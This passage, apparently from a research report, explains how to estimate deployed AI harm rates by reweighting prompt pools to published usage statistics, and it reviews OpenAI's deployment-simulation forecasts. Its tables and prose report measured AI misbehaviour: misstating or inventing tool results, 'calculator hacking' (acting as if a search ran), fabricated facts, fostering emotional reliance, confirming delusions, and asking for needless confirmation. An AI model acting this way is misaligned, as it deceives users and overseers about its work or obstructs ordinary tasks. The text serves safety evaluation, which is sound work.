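By duality, the upper bound is also the smallest value of a + Σ_j b_j c_j among all weighted sums a + Σ_j b_j h_j(x) that are at least as large as g(x) for every case. In the example, the minimizing sum assigns each type its highest failure rate: 0.01% for ordinary prompts, 0.02% for coding and 10% for distress. Weighting these rates by the published shares gives 31.0 per 100,000. The lower bound uses each type's lowest rate, which is zero for distress. If every kind of case could occur in real use, the two bounds are equal only when g(x) can itself be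 written as a + Σ_j b_j h_j(x).

The width of the range depends on how finely the evaluator divides the cases. Suppose each prompt is a separate case, with one recorded reply that either failed or succeeded. Every type contains prompts with each outcome, so the linear program can put a type's entire share on its failures or on its successes. The range is then 0% to 100%, which is useless. The populations at these extremes are also unrealistic, because with twenty published totals the program can put all the weight on 21 prompts out of a million.

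To get a useful range, the evaluator has to assume something more. One option is to group prompts into kinds that each have a constant failure rate, as in the example. Another is to limit the weights. If every prompt's true share is between a third of and three times the share the projection gives it, the range is 4.3 to 38.9 failures per 100,000. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) combines limits of this kind with known facts about a population, such as a survey's response rate or the average of a characteristic. According to the paper, using sample estimates as exact constraints can exclude the true population, so the constraints need some slack.

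### What such ranges look like with real data

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data confine it to a range without fixing its value. Charles Manski developed much of the theory. In *Regressions, Short and Long* (2000; journal version 2002), Cross and Manski studied a problem from political science. Election records give the votes in each district and a census gives its demographic make-up, but neither shows how each group voted. Cross and Manski derived sharp bounds on how each group voted, and found that assuming some characteristics make no difference to the outcome narrows the bounds, in many cases to a single value.

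Trial reports pose a similar problem. Li, Litvin and Manski (2022), in *Partial Identification of Personalized Treatment Response with Trial-reported Analyses of Binary Subgroups*, examined a trial of the diabetes drug empagliflozin with about 7,000 patients. The report gave the frequency of the main outcome (a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes) separately by age, sex and blood sugar level. Among patients on the drug, all six frequencies were between 9.1% and 11.4%. The sharp bounds on the risk for a man under 65 with lower blood sugar still run from 0% to 100%, so a doctor can't conclude from these frequencies that his risk is also about 10%. The bounds for the other seven combinations of age, sex and blood sugar level are practically the same.

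The bounds are so wide because any of these combinations could be almost empty. Of the patients on the drug, 44.6% were 65 or older, 28.8% were women and 31.5% had higher blood sugar. These shares add up to more than 100%, so almost every patient could have belonged to at least one of the three groups, leaving almost no men under 65 with lower blood sugar. Any risk in a nearly empty group is consistent with the published averages.

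Li and colleagues then assumed that changing one characteristic changes the risk by at most five percentage points. That narrowed the range for younger men with lower blood sugar to between 6.0% and 13.3%, though the bounds for the drug and the placebo still did not show which was better. When they allowed differences of 10 or 20 points, the upper bounds remained informative but most of the lower bounds did not.

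Low harm rates in separate groups can hide a much higher rate where the groups overlap. Suppose teenagers write 10% of messages, 10% of messages arrive late at night, and each group has a harm rate of 10 per 100,000 messages. If 1% of messages come from teenagers late at night, the harm rate for those messages could be as high as 100 per 100,000, because all the harm in both groups could fall in the overlap.

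*Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (Moon, 2024) considers school districts that publish an overall exam pass rate and separate breakdowns of their students by characteristics such as race and income. Without further assumptions, such data cannot show which of two groups does better, because they are always consistent with both groups having the same pass rate within each district. In data from Rhode Island, the bounds on the gaps between groups were very wide, and assuming that pass rates rise or fall consistently with a characteristic narrowed them only slightly. Similarly, a monthly harm rate and the monthly share of teenage users cannot by themselves show whether teenagers receive harmful replies more often than adults.

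Unlike a reader of a trial report, the evaluator can see the new model's reply to every prompt in the pool. If the model behaves the same way in the pool as it does with users, only the mix of prompts in real use is unknown. Li and colleagues had to treat both the mix of patients and their outcomes as unknown, which makes the problem nonlinear and much harder to compute.

### Why KL divergence hardly registers a rare harm

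Minimum KL picks one distribution from the range, but a rare harm has almost no influence on the choice. In the table above, the distribution with 31.0 failures is only 1.2% further from the pool than the one with 13.0, although its failure rate is more than twice as high.

The cost of moving a rate from p to c, while leaving everything else in proportion, is

c log(c/p) + (1 − c) log[(1 − c)/(1 − p)].

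Raising the rate from 1 to 10 per 100,000 requires a KL divergence of 0.00023 − 0.00009 = 0.00014 nats. Moving a common characteristic from 50% to 50.8% requires about the same. Matching the three published shares required 0.379 nats, about 2,700 times as much. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weights over all cases, so even a tenfold weight has little effect when it applies to one case in 10,000.

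Despite the small number, good data can distinguish the two rates. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, then 100,000 labelled messages from real use would typically favour it over a rate of 1 per 100,000 by about a million to one. But an evaluator with only the published totals does not have those messages.

The same insensitivity can affect the reference. Developers usually train a generative model to minimise its average log loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to the training cases. If a harm occurs 10 times per 100,000 cases and the model produces it only once per 100,000, the error adds just 0.00014 nats per case to the loss. A developer comparing two versions of a generator could easily miss a difference that small. The rare rate may be badly wrong before any reweighting, and minimum KL will not correct it unless a published statistic provides information about it.

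### Missing cases

If a sample contains no harmful cases, no reweighting can match a positive harm rate, and a solver given that target will increase the multiplier without limit. If a generator produces a harm once per 100,000 cases on average, a sample of 100,000 contains none with probability (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or 37%. An evaluator would need about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

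The problem is easier to miss when the harm rate is not a constraint. The solver then converges normally, the weighted sample matches every published total, and the estimated harm rate is zero. Linear programming does not reveal the problem either. If every recorded failure probability in the sample is zero, the upper and lower bounds on the harm rate are also zero, which looks like certainty that the model is safe.

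As a precaution, the evaluator can assume that a small share of real messages are unlike any in the pool and that all of them produce failures. If that share is 0.01%, the upper bound rises by about 10 failures per 100,000 messages. The evaluator has to choose the share by judgement, but the choice is explicit.

Drawing a larger sample helps only if the generator can produce the missing cases. Fuller and colleagues dropped a target for the 9% of TRIBE patients on FOLFOXIRI who were still alive without progression at 42 months, because the simulator had produced no patient who went beyond 40.2 months. A generator can therefore miss even an outcome that is fairly common in real patients, and it can much more easily miss harms that occur once in 10,000 messages. Unless a method can extrapolate from less serious failures, somebody has to find or write examples of the missing kind.

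### Effective sample size can look healthy

The effective sample size can stay high even when the estimate of a rare harm depends on very few cases.

Suppose a pool of 100,000 prompts contains only ten distress prompts, and the published share of distress messages is 0.2%. Each of the ten gets a weight of 20, and every other prompt gets a weight of 0.998. The effective sample size is

100,000² / (10 × 20² + 99,990 × 0.998²), or about 96,500.

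That is 96.5% of the pool, which most analysts would consider excellent. But each of the ten distress prompts now represents 20 messages in every 100,000, so each failure on one adds 20 per 100,000 to the estimated deployment rate. If the model's true failure rate on such prompts is 10%, there is a 35% chance that it fails on none of the ten, making their estimated contribution zero, and a 26% chance that it fails on two or more, making the estimate at least double the true contribution.

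In the original example the effective sample size was much lower, at 61%, because the pool had too many coding prompts and too few ordinary ones. With the same mix, a pool of 100,000 prompts would contain 10,000 distress prompts, and the model would fail on about 100 of them. The pool's estimate of the failure rate on distress prompts would be far more reliable, despite the lower effective sample size.

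A better check uses the same formula but counts only the failures. If gᵢ is 1 when the model failed on prompt i and 0 otherwise, the effective number of failures is

(Σ wᵢgᵢ)² / Σ (wᵢgᵢ)².

With one failure among the ten distress prompts and none elsewhere, this number equals 1. It should appear next to any estimated harm rate, along with the raw count of failures. Neither number accounts for kinds of failure that are missing from the pool.

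### Statistics that narrow the range

Each additional published figure either narrows the range or leaves it unchanged. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) makes the same point about known features of a population, such as the symmetry of its distribution. How much the range narrows depends on which figure is added.

Suppose severe distress prompts are the ones that occur in long conversations, and that conversation length does not affect failures on other prompts. A company could then add various figures to its usage report.

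| Additional published figure | Possible failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0 to 31.0 |
| 5% of all messages are in long conversations | 11.0 to 31.0 |
| At most 0.05% of all messages are about distress and in long conversations | 11.0 to 16.0 |
| Exactly 0.05% of all messages are | 16.0 |
| The previous model failed on 5% of distress messages | 16.0 |

The share of long conversations alone does not help, because that 5% could include all of the distress messages or none of them. A cross-tabulation of topic by length determines the rate, because it gives the share of messages in the context where the model fails. Even an upper limit on that share rules out three quarters of the range of possible rates. For a rare harm, one figure about the dangerous context can therefore narrow the estimate more than many figures about general use.

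The last row uses a subgroup rate for an earlier model. Suppose the evaluator also ran that model on the pool, and it failed on 20% of severe prompts and no mild ones. Its failure rate of 5% among real distress messages then implies that a quarter of them were severe. The new model fails on 10% of severe prompts, so distress messages contribute 5 failures per 100,000 and the total is 16.0. This works only if people send the new model the same mix of messages and if the company and the evaluator define failure the same way.

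Figures for several countries or months can also help. In *Learning Demographic-Conditioned Mobility Trajectories with Aggregate Supervision*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained ATLAS, a generator of people's daily movements, using each region's totals and demographic make-up. They prove that matching the totals recovers each demographic group's average for the measured features if the regions differ enough in demographic make-up. Other aspects of a group's behaviour can still be wrong. In tests on data with known demographics, the divergence between generated and real movements was 12% to 69% lower than for a generator that ignored demographics.

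The proof assumes that a demographic group behaves the same way in every region. Moon tested an assumption of this kind on the Rhode Island exam results and found that no set of pass rates satisfied it.

Small differences in usage between regions also magnify errors in the overall rates. Suppose distress messages make up 0.2% of use in one country and 0.4% in another, and an evaluator infers the failure rate on distress messages from the difference between the countries' overall failure rates. An error of 1 per 100,000 in one overall rate changes the inferred rate by 0.00001/0.002, or half a percentage point, which is half the true rate if that rate is 1%.

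A company that wants outsiders to estimate a particular quantity should choose the statistics it publishes for that purpose. Asiaee and Aryan demonstrated this for the average effect of a treatment. Standard sets of totals can reproduce a dataset closely and still distort the effect, so they released totals of patient characteristics for each treatment group, with and without weighting by the outcome. Their analysis allowed for the noise added for privacy, and under strict privacy settings its confidence intervals contained the true effect at least 99.8% of the time, compared with at most 35.2% when they treated synthetic records as real. Under looser privacy settings, however, the standard totals often gave more accurate single estimates.

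### Using the harm rate as a constraint

If an evaluator adds a published harm rate to the constraints, matching that rate does not test the pool. For a published rate of 17.0 failures per 100,000, the weighted pool will have a failure rate of exactly 17.0 per 100,000, even if the pool was badly chosen, provided that some weighting can reach all the targets.

The constraint can still help estimate other quantities. In the example with mild and severe prompts, a total of 17.0 implies that 30% of distress messages are severe, if the published rate and the evaluator's results are for the same model. But a published rate used as a constraint cannot also test the method, because a test requires a forecast of held-out data.

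### The case for the projection

The projection's answer of 13.0 is still a reasonable guess for someone who has to name one number for the example and has no reason to think that real distress messages are more or less severe than the pool's. If the published totals are correct, the Pythagorean identity also guarantees that the reweighted pool is closer to real use than the original pool by exactly D(Q*‖P), or 0.379 nats, whatever the true mix of mild and severe messages is.

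The guarantee covers the distribution as a whole, so reweighting can still make the estimate of an individual rare rate worse. Suppose only 1% of the pool's distress prompts were severe but the model failed on every one of them. The pool's raw failure rate would still be 113 per 100,000, and the projection's estimate would still be 13.0. If all real distress messages were severe, the true rate would be 211, and the raw rate would be closer to it than the projection's estimate.

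The accuracy of the guess therefore depends on the reference model. Fuller and colleagues call quantities that the constraints do not fix "model-identified". If the model has learned the right relationships, a reconstruction can be accurate for subgroups and outcomes that no report has tabulated. In the BREAKWATER forecast, the effect of the BRAF mutation had to come from the model. The model at first badly underestimated this effect, and even a perfect match to the older trials' survival curves would not have revealed the error.

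An evaluator can report the projection's estimate along with the range and the assumptions that produced it. Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the decision. If a company's limit for release is 50 failures per 100,000 messages, a model with a range of 11.0 to 31.0 passes, provided the pool contains every important kind of message. If the limit is 20, the range includes both acceptable and unacceptable rates, and the company needs to find out how many of its distress messages are severe.

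## Using published AI deployment statistics as constraints

To apply FRESH to an AI system, an evaluator needs a counterpart for each part of a clinical trial. The prompt takes the place of the patient and includes the whole conversation up to the model's reply.

| Clinical trial | AI deployment |
|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Products and users that the figures cover |
| Patient characteristics | Topic, language, length, available tools, signs of distress |
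| Treatment | Model version |
| Outcome | Whether the reply fails by a stated standard |
| Baseline table | Published shares of contexts |
| Survival figures | Published failure rates |

Fuller and colleagues treat the drug regimen as another patient characteristic and fix it in Stage 1. Unrecorded differences between the trials' patients can then bias a comparison of regimens, as in the pancreatic comparison. An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving two models the same prompts. But anyone who compares two models' published failure rates from different months assumes that the users were alike.

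The analogy is weaker for the characteristics, because a trial records them before treatment starts, whereas a model helps shape the conversation it is in. If an old model encouraged lonely users to keep talking, it produced more long conversations about loneliness. Weights that match the old model's published conversation lengths then give the new model a mix of conversations it might never have produced.

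### Contexts and failures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal intent or emotional reliance. These figures describe people and what they write, so they belong with the baseline table. OpenAI called them initial estimates and gave no sample size, list of exclusions or classifier error rates. It published only relative changes in failures, reporting that a model update cut undesired replies by about 65% for mental health and for self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Without a starting rate, these reductions are not enough to calculate the failure rate before or after the update.

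Anthropic's figures mix the contexts of conversations with failures by the AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small model first screened out conversations that were barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe rating for reality distortion means that the AI confirmed delusions or made up information, which is a failure, but a severe rating for action distortion means that the user handed over many decisions, which is largely a fact about the user.

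*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), the research paper behind OpenAI's deployment simulation, gives the clearest failure rates, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT's GPT-5-series Thinking models. For GPT-5.4, the sample was about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (which gives other software access to the models), the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for their most sensitive questions, so the exclusions could skew the rates for the harms of interest.

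| Published figure | Value | Unit | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | Weekly users | Context |
| The same | 0.01% | Messages | Context |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Weekly users | Context |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent (OpenAI) | 0.05% | Messages | Context |
| Heightened emotional attachment (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Weekly users | Context |
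| The same | 0.03% | Messages | Context |
| Severe user vulnerability (Sharma and colleagues) | About 1 in 300 | Conversations | Context |
| Severe reality distortion potential (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% | Conversations | Failure |
| Unsafe help with self-harm, GPT-5.4 (Williams and colleagues) | 3.7 per 100,000 | Assistant replies | Failure |
| Disallowed sexual content, GPT-5.4 (Williams and colleagues) | 110.2 per 100,000 | Assistant replies | Failure |
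| Fabricated facts, GPT-5.4 (Williams and colleagues) | 322.3 per 100,000 | Assistant replies | Failure |

General usage figures add more contexts, such as the split of ChatGPT messages into asking, doing and expressing. According to Anthropic's summary of the disempowerment study, about 40% of Claude conversations involve software development, 38% education and career, and 26% business and finance. These shares add up to more than 100%, so one conversation can have several topics. An evaluator therefore has to solve for the multipliers together instead of dividing each published share by its pool share.

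Sharma and colleagues also give failure rates by topic, which would work as subgroup constraints. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% for software development.

Multiplying the share of usage in a given context by the failure rate on a test gives a rough estimate of how often the failure occurs in deployment. OpenAI's October post reports context shares and how often the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards on difficult test conversations, from which we can calculate a failure rate. We can then compare the estimates with later production rates.

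| | Share of messages | Failures on difficult tests | Product, per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in production | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 9% | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 8% | 0.8 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 3% | 0.9 | 12.6 | 32.1 |

The production rates are for later models and a narrower set of users, so the numbers need not agree. But OpenAI chose hard test conversations, which should make the products too high, and two of the three are 4 to 36 times lower than the production rates. The third, for self-harm, is close to the production rate, but this may be luck. GPT-5.4's emotional reliance failures are slightly more common than the messages that OpenAI had flagged for attachment, at 32.1 against 30 per 100,000. This is possible because a reply can encourage dependence in someone who has shown no sign of it.

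### Carrying a failure rate to a new model

A published failure rate constrains the model that produced it. Suppose an old model's published rate is 30 failures per 100,000 replies. The evaluator runs that model on a pool weighted to match the published contexts and finds only 10 failures per 100,000. On the same weighted pool, the new model's rate is 5 per 100,000.

Stage 2 of FRESH would keep the weights and roughly triple the old model's odds of failure on every prompt. That makes sense for patients because their outcomes come from a simulator that may be wrong. Here, the evaluator has seen the old model's actual replies, so the missing 20 failures more likely come from dangerous contexts that the pool lacks or underweights, or from a company grader with a stricter standard. Any conclusion about the new model from these failures depends on an assumption that the evaluator cannot check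 with the data.

| Assumption | New model's rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| The new model makes none of the missing failures | 5 |
| Its failures rise in the same proportion as the old model's | 15 |
| It makes all 20 of the missing failures | 25 |

Reusing the old rate unchanged is also risky. Hateful content occurred in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. The rate of misstating or inventing a tool's results rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The model is not the only cause of such changes. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, and they note that OpenAI updated system prompts during that time.

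### Users, conversations and messages

Suppose 1,000 users have 20 conversations each in a week, and two of them have one affected conversation. The rate is 2/1,000, or 0.2% of users, but 2/20,000, or 0.01% of conversations. In general,

share of conversations = share of users × (affected conversations per affected user) / (conversations per user).

The same formula works for messages. OpenAI's two figures for psychosis or mania imply that an affected user sends about a seventh as many flagged messages as an average user sends in total. Because OpenAI rounded both figures, the true fraction could be anywhere from a fifteenth to nearly a quarter. The two suicide figures can't be used this way because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure does not.

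The period a statistic covers also matters. If 0.07% of users are affected each week, the share affected at some point in a year could range from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they are new people every week.

An evaluator cannot apply a user-level figure directly to a pool of separate prompts. Whether someone counts as an affected user depends on everything they wrote that week, so the figure is not the average of any function of a single prompt. The evaluator has to either convert it to a message-level figure, with the uncertainty just described, or build the pool from simulated users who each have a week of conversations.

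### Errors in the classifier

Companies count rare events with automated classifiers, and even a small error rate can produce more false positives than real cases. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of affected messages) and 99.9% specificity (it correctly passes 99.9% of the others). If the true rate is 0.01%, a million messages contain 100 affected ones. The classifier flags 90 of these, along with 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. The measured rate is therefore about 0.109%, roughly eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flags are correct.

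Someone who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers above, this gives 0.01%, but the result is very sensitive to the specificity. If the evaluator believes the specificity is 99.91%, the answer is 0.021%, and at 99.89% it is negative. Measuring the specificity with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 100,000 hand-labelled harmless messages. A company with access to the messages can avoid most of this labelling by checking the 1,090 flags by hand, finding the 90 correct ones and dividing by the sensitivity to get 100.

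OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching enough real cases means accepting some false positives. If 0.01% is the raw share of messages flagged for psychosis or mania, the classifier wrongly flags at most 0.01% of messages, so its specificity is at least about 99.99%, but most of its flags could still be wrong.

Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings. This is a loose standard for a severe category, because a moderate case rated as severe still counts as agreement. According to Anthropic's summary, moderate reality distortion occurs in about 1 in 245 conversations, or 408 per 100,000. If the classifier rated just 5% of these as severe, they would make up about 20 of the 76 severe cases per 100,000. The screening step instead lowers the measured rate, because it misses slightly more than 10% of the conversations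 with any moderate or severe rating.

Sharma and colleagues published the prompts behind their ratings, so an outsider could run the same classifier on a pool and match the flagged share directly. Matching the share without correcting it can fail badly when the pool contains many more distress prompts than real use. Take the classifier from the example above and a pool in which 10% of prompts are about distress. The classifier flags 90% of these, and matching a flagged share of 0.109% gives every flagged prompt a weight of about 0.012. The distress prompts it missed make up 1% of the pool, and the solver gives them the same weight as any other unflagged prompt, 1.1. Distress then makes up 1.2% of the weighted pool, 120 times the true share of 0.01%. It is safer to correct the published rate first and then apply it to the evaluator's own labels.

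### Choosing the reference distribution

An evaluation suite is the easiest reference to obtain and contains many difficult cases. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include results on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compare these results with production rates.

| GPT-5.4 | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in production |
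|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The model failed about 1,200 times as often on the violence prompts as in production, but only about 150 times as often on the hate prompts, so no single factor converts test failure rates to production rates. On the suite's extremism prompts, the model produced almost no failures to weight.

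Public chat logs start much closer to real use. The best known is WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats, and people who agree to this may avoid sensitive subjects. The conversations are also old and short. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) sampled about 100,000 of them, of which about 67% had two user messages or fewer and 3% contained only a greeting. Very few involve a model working through a long task with tools. Still, failure rates measured on WildChat were within about a factor of three of production rates on average.

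Rare contexts remain scarce in such logs. If signs of psychosis or mania occur in WildChat as often as in OpenAI's figures, about ten of every 100,000 prompts would show them. Benchmarks built from chat logs are not a substitute for the logs. According to *K-Bench* (2026), WildBench consists of 1,024 challenging tasks selected from over a million logs, a selection that removes the natural frequencies that made the logs useful. RealClawBench's 281 tasks, drawn from real sessions between developers and AI agents, do preserve the source distribution, but they include only tasks whose results a program can check.

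Simulated users can supply any number of conversations in any context, and the evaluator knows each user's age, mood and purpose. But language models tend to produce typical people. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that simulated groups vary too little and cluster around stereotyped answers. This is a serious defect here because harmful conversations often involve unusual people. A practical compromise is to take ordinary use from public logs, add written or simulated cases for rare contexts, and weight each part to match published shares.

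### Existing attempts to reweight

No published study appears to have used minimum-KL or raking weights to estimate an AI harm rate from deployment statistics, though one could exist outside research preprints, where such work usually appears. Several studies have applied these weights to related problems.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026), the closest work, recalculates AI agents' scores for a stated mix of tasks, giving each kind of task its target share, as minimum KL would. If any agent lacks results for a kind of task in the target, the procedure marks the comparison as unsupported. Huang compared the top ten agents in pairs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, giving each software project equal weight. Of the 45 comparisons, 39 were too uncertain to name a winner, 5 were stable and 1 depended on the task mix. Sampling noise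 mattered far more than the weights, and it would be worse for failures that occur a few times in 100,000 replies.

Huang also computes how far the task mix would have to shift before the leading agent lost its lead. An evaluator could similarly compute how far usage would have to shift before the failure rate reached a release limit. In the earlier example with mild and severe distress prompts, the projection gave 13.0 failures per 100,000. Moving 0.07% of all messages from mild to severe would raise the rate to 20. If the limit is 20, the decision depends on a shift far too small to appear in a general usage report.

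Other papers use simpler weights or only propose weighting. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) tests language models on a medical dataset with equal numbers of stroke and non-stroke cases, then weights the results to match the original 4.87% stroke rate. This is an I-projection with one constraint, which gives each stroke case a weight of 0.097 and every other case 1.90. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests weighting the prompts of two chat benchmarks by how often each kind of prompt occurs in use. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) tries entropy balancing and raking to correct for unrepresentative test patients, and cautions that matching averages and variances can miss other features that cause the bias.

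Researchers have done more to align simulated people with population figures. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (2026) builds synthetic populations from census tables, and *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) selects personas so that their personality traits follow the human distribution.

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared a million synthetic Korean personas released by Nvidia with official statistics on the mix of sex, age group and province. The share of any group defined by these traits could be off by up to 1.81 percentage points against the population register for April 2026, but by at most 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The personas were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came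 entirely from the choice of official figures. Raking cut the variation between reference months to about a fifth. The problem is harder for an evaluator using AI deployment statistics, because the mix of AI use can change much faster than a country's population. Even an error limit of 0.56 points, or 560 per 100,000, is very loose for a harm that occurs ten times in 100,000. The limit also assumes that synthetic personas respond like real people of the same sex, age group and province, which Song and Hong did not test.

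Researchers rarely release the individual answers from psychology experiments, so Ye and colleagues assembled virtual respondents whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and treatment effects of 63 studies. They trained a language model, Chiron, on these respondents and tested its responses by having it simulate 15 other studies. Chiron got the direction of the effect right in 90.5% of cases. Its average error in the size of an effect was 0.224 standard deviations, compared with 1.254 or more for leading general-purpose models. This is encouraging for reconstruction from published statistics, but 8 of the 15 test studies appear, from their study codes, to come from articles that also supplied training studies, which would make the test easier. The outcomes were also all ordinary questionnaire answers, not rare events.

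## What replayed conversations show about predicting harm rates

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the closest existing test of whether anyone can forecast an AI system's harm rates, although it uses no weights. Williams and colleagues compared its forecasts with failure rates in real use. The simulation replays conversations from real users, so its mix of contexts is already close to the right one. The remaining errors suggest how well an evaluator could do with nearly perfect weights.

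### The five steps

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent use of the current model. Keep the conversation prefix up to each message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each category, and use the share of failing replies as the forecast.
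5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare.

Each replay covers a single reply, so it cannot show how the user would have answered the new model, or how the conversation would have differed if the new model had also written the earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 failure categories, 11 are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

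The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

The automated search in step 3 has succeeded once so far. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. When the researchers later applied the automated search to simulated GPT-5.1 replies, it found the behaviour, so it would have given a warning before release. They call this limited evidence because calculator hacking was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated that a new kind occurring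 in more than 2.9 of every 100,000 replies would almost certainly have appeared at least ten times in the sample. To rule out such a kind, they had to assume that the search recognises every kind that appears at least ten times.

### Forecasting the direction of change

A developer may first want to know whether a harm will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts on this question. Across the three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

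Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where every model scored 0.0%, so the results could not be used to predict a direction of change. Without those three cases, deployment simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extremism cases still count in favor of deployment simulation, because a test that no model fails is useless for forecasting. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

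Deployment simulation got only one large change wrong, the change in the rate of sexual content. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

### Forecasting the rate itself

Across all 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast with roughly the right order of magnitude in each category would correlate strongly with them. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

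Forecasting that the new model will fail exactly as often as the previous one takes much less compute. For GPT-5.4, the median error of that forecast was also about 1.5-fold, though the two methods erred in different cases.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
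| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Deployment simulation forecast the tripling of invented tool results almost exactly. It missed a similar rise in emotional reliance, and its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

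To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood. If graders find K failures in N real replies, a forecast rate p gets the score

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is the observed rate, K/N. Any other forecast scores worse by exactly the KL divergence between the observed rate and the forecast. The score therefore gives little weight to large relative errors on rare events, as KL divergence does. The 21-fold error on calculator hacking added 0.0007 nats per reply, less than the 0.0010 nats added by a 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts, which are nine times as common.

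By this score, deployment simulation did better than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if chance alone decided which method did better in each category, an average at least this favourable to simulation would occur 66% of the time. The result does not support the claim that simulation forecasts rates better overall.

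The average depends heavily on one category, fabricated facts. Simulation was slightly ahead in the blinded analysis (p = 0.20), but only because a transcription error recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error put simulation behind, though it would have been ahead again if the test had left out fabricated facts.

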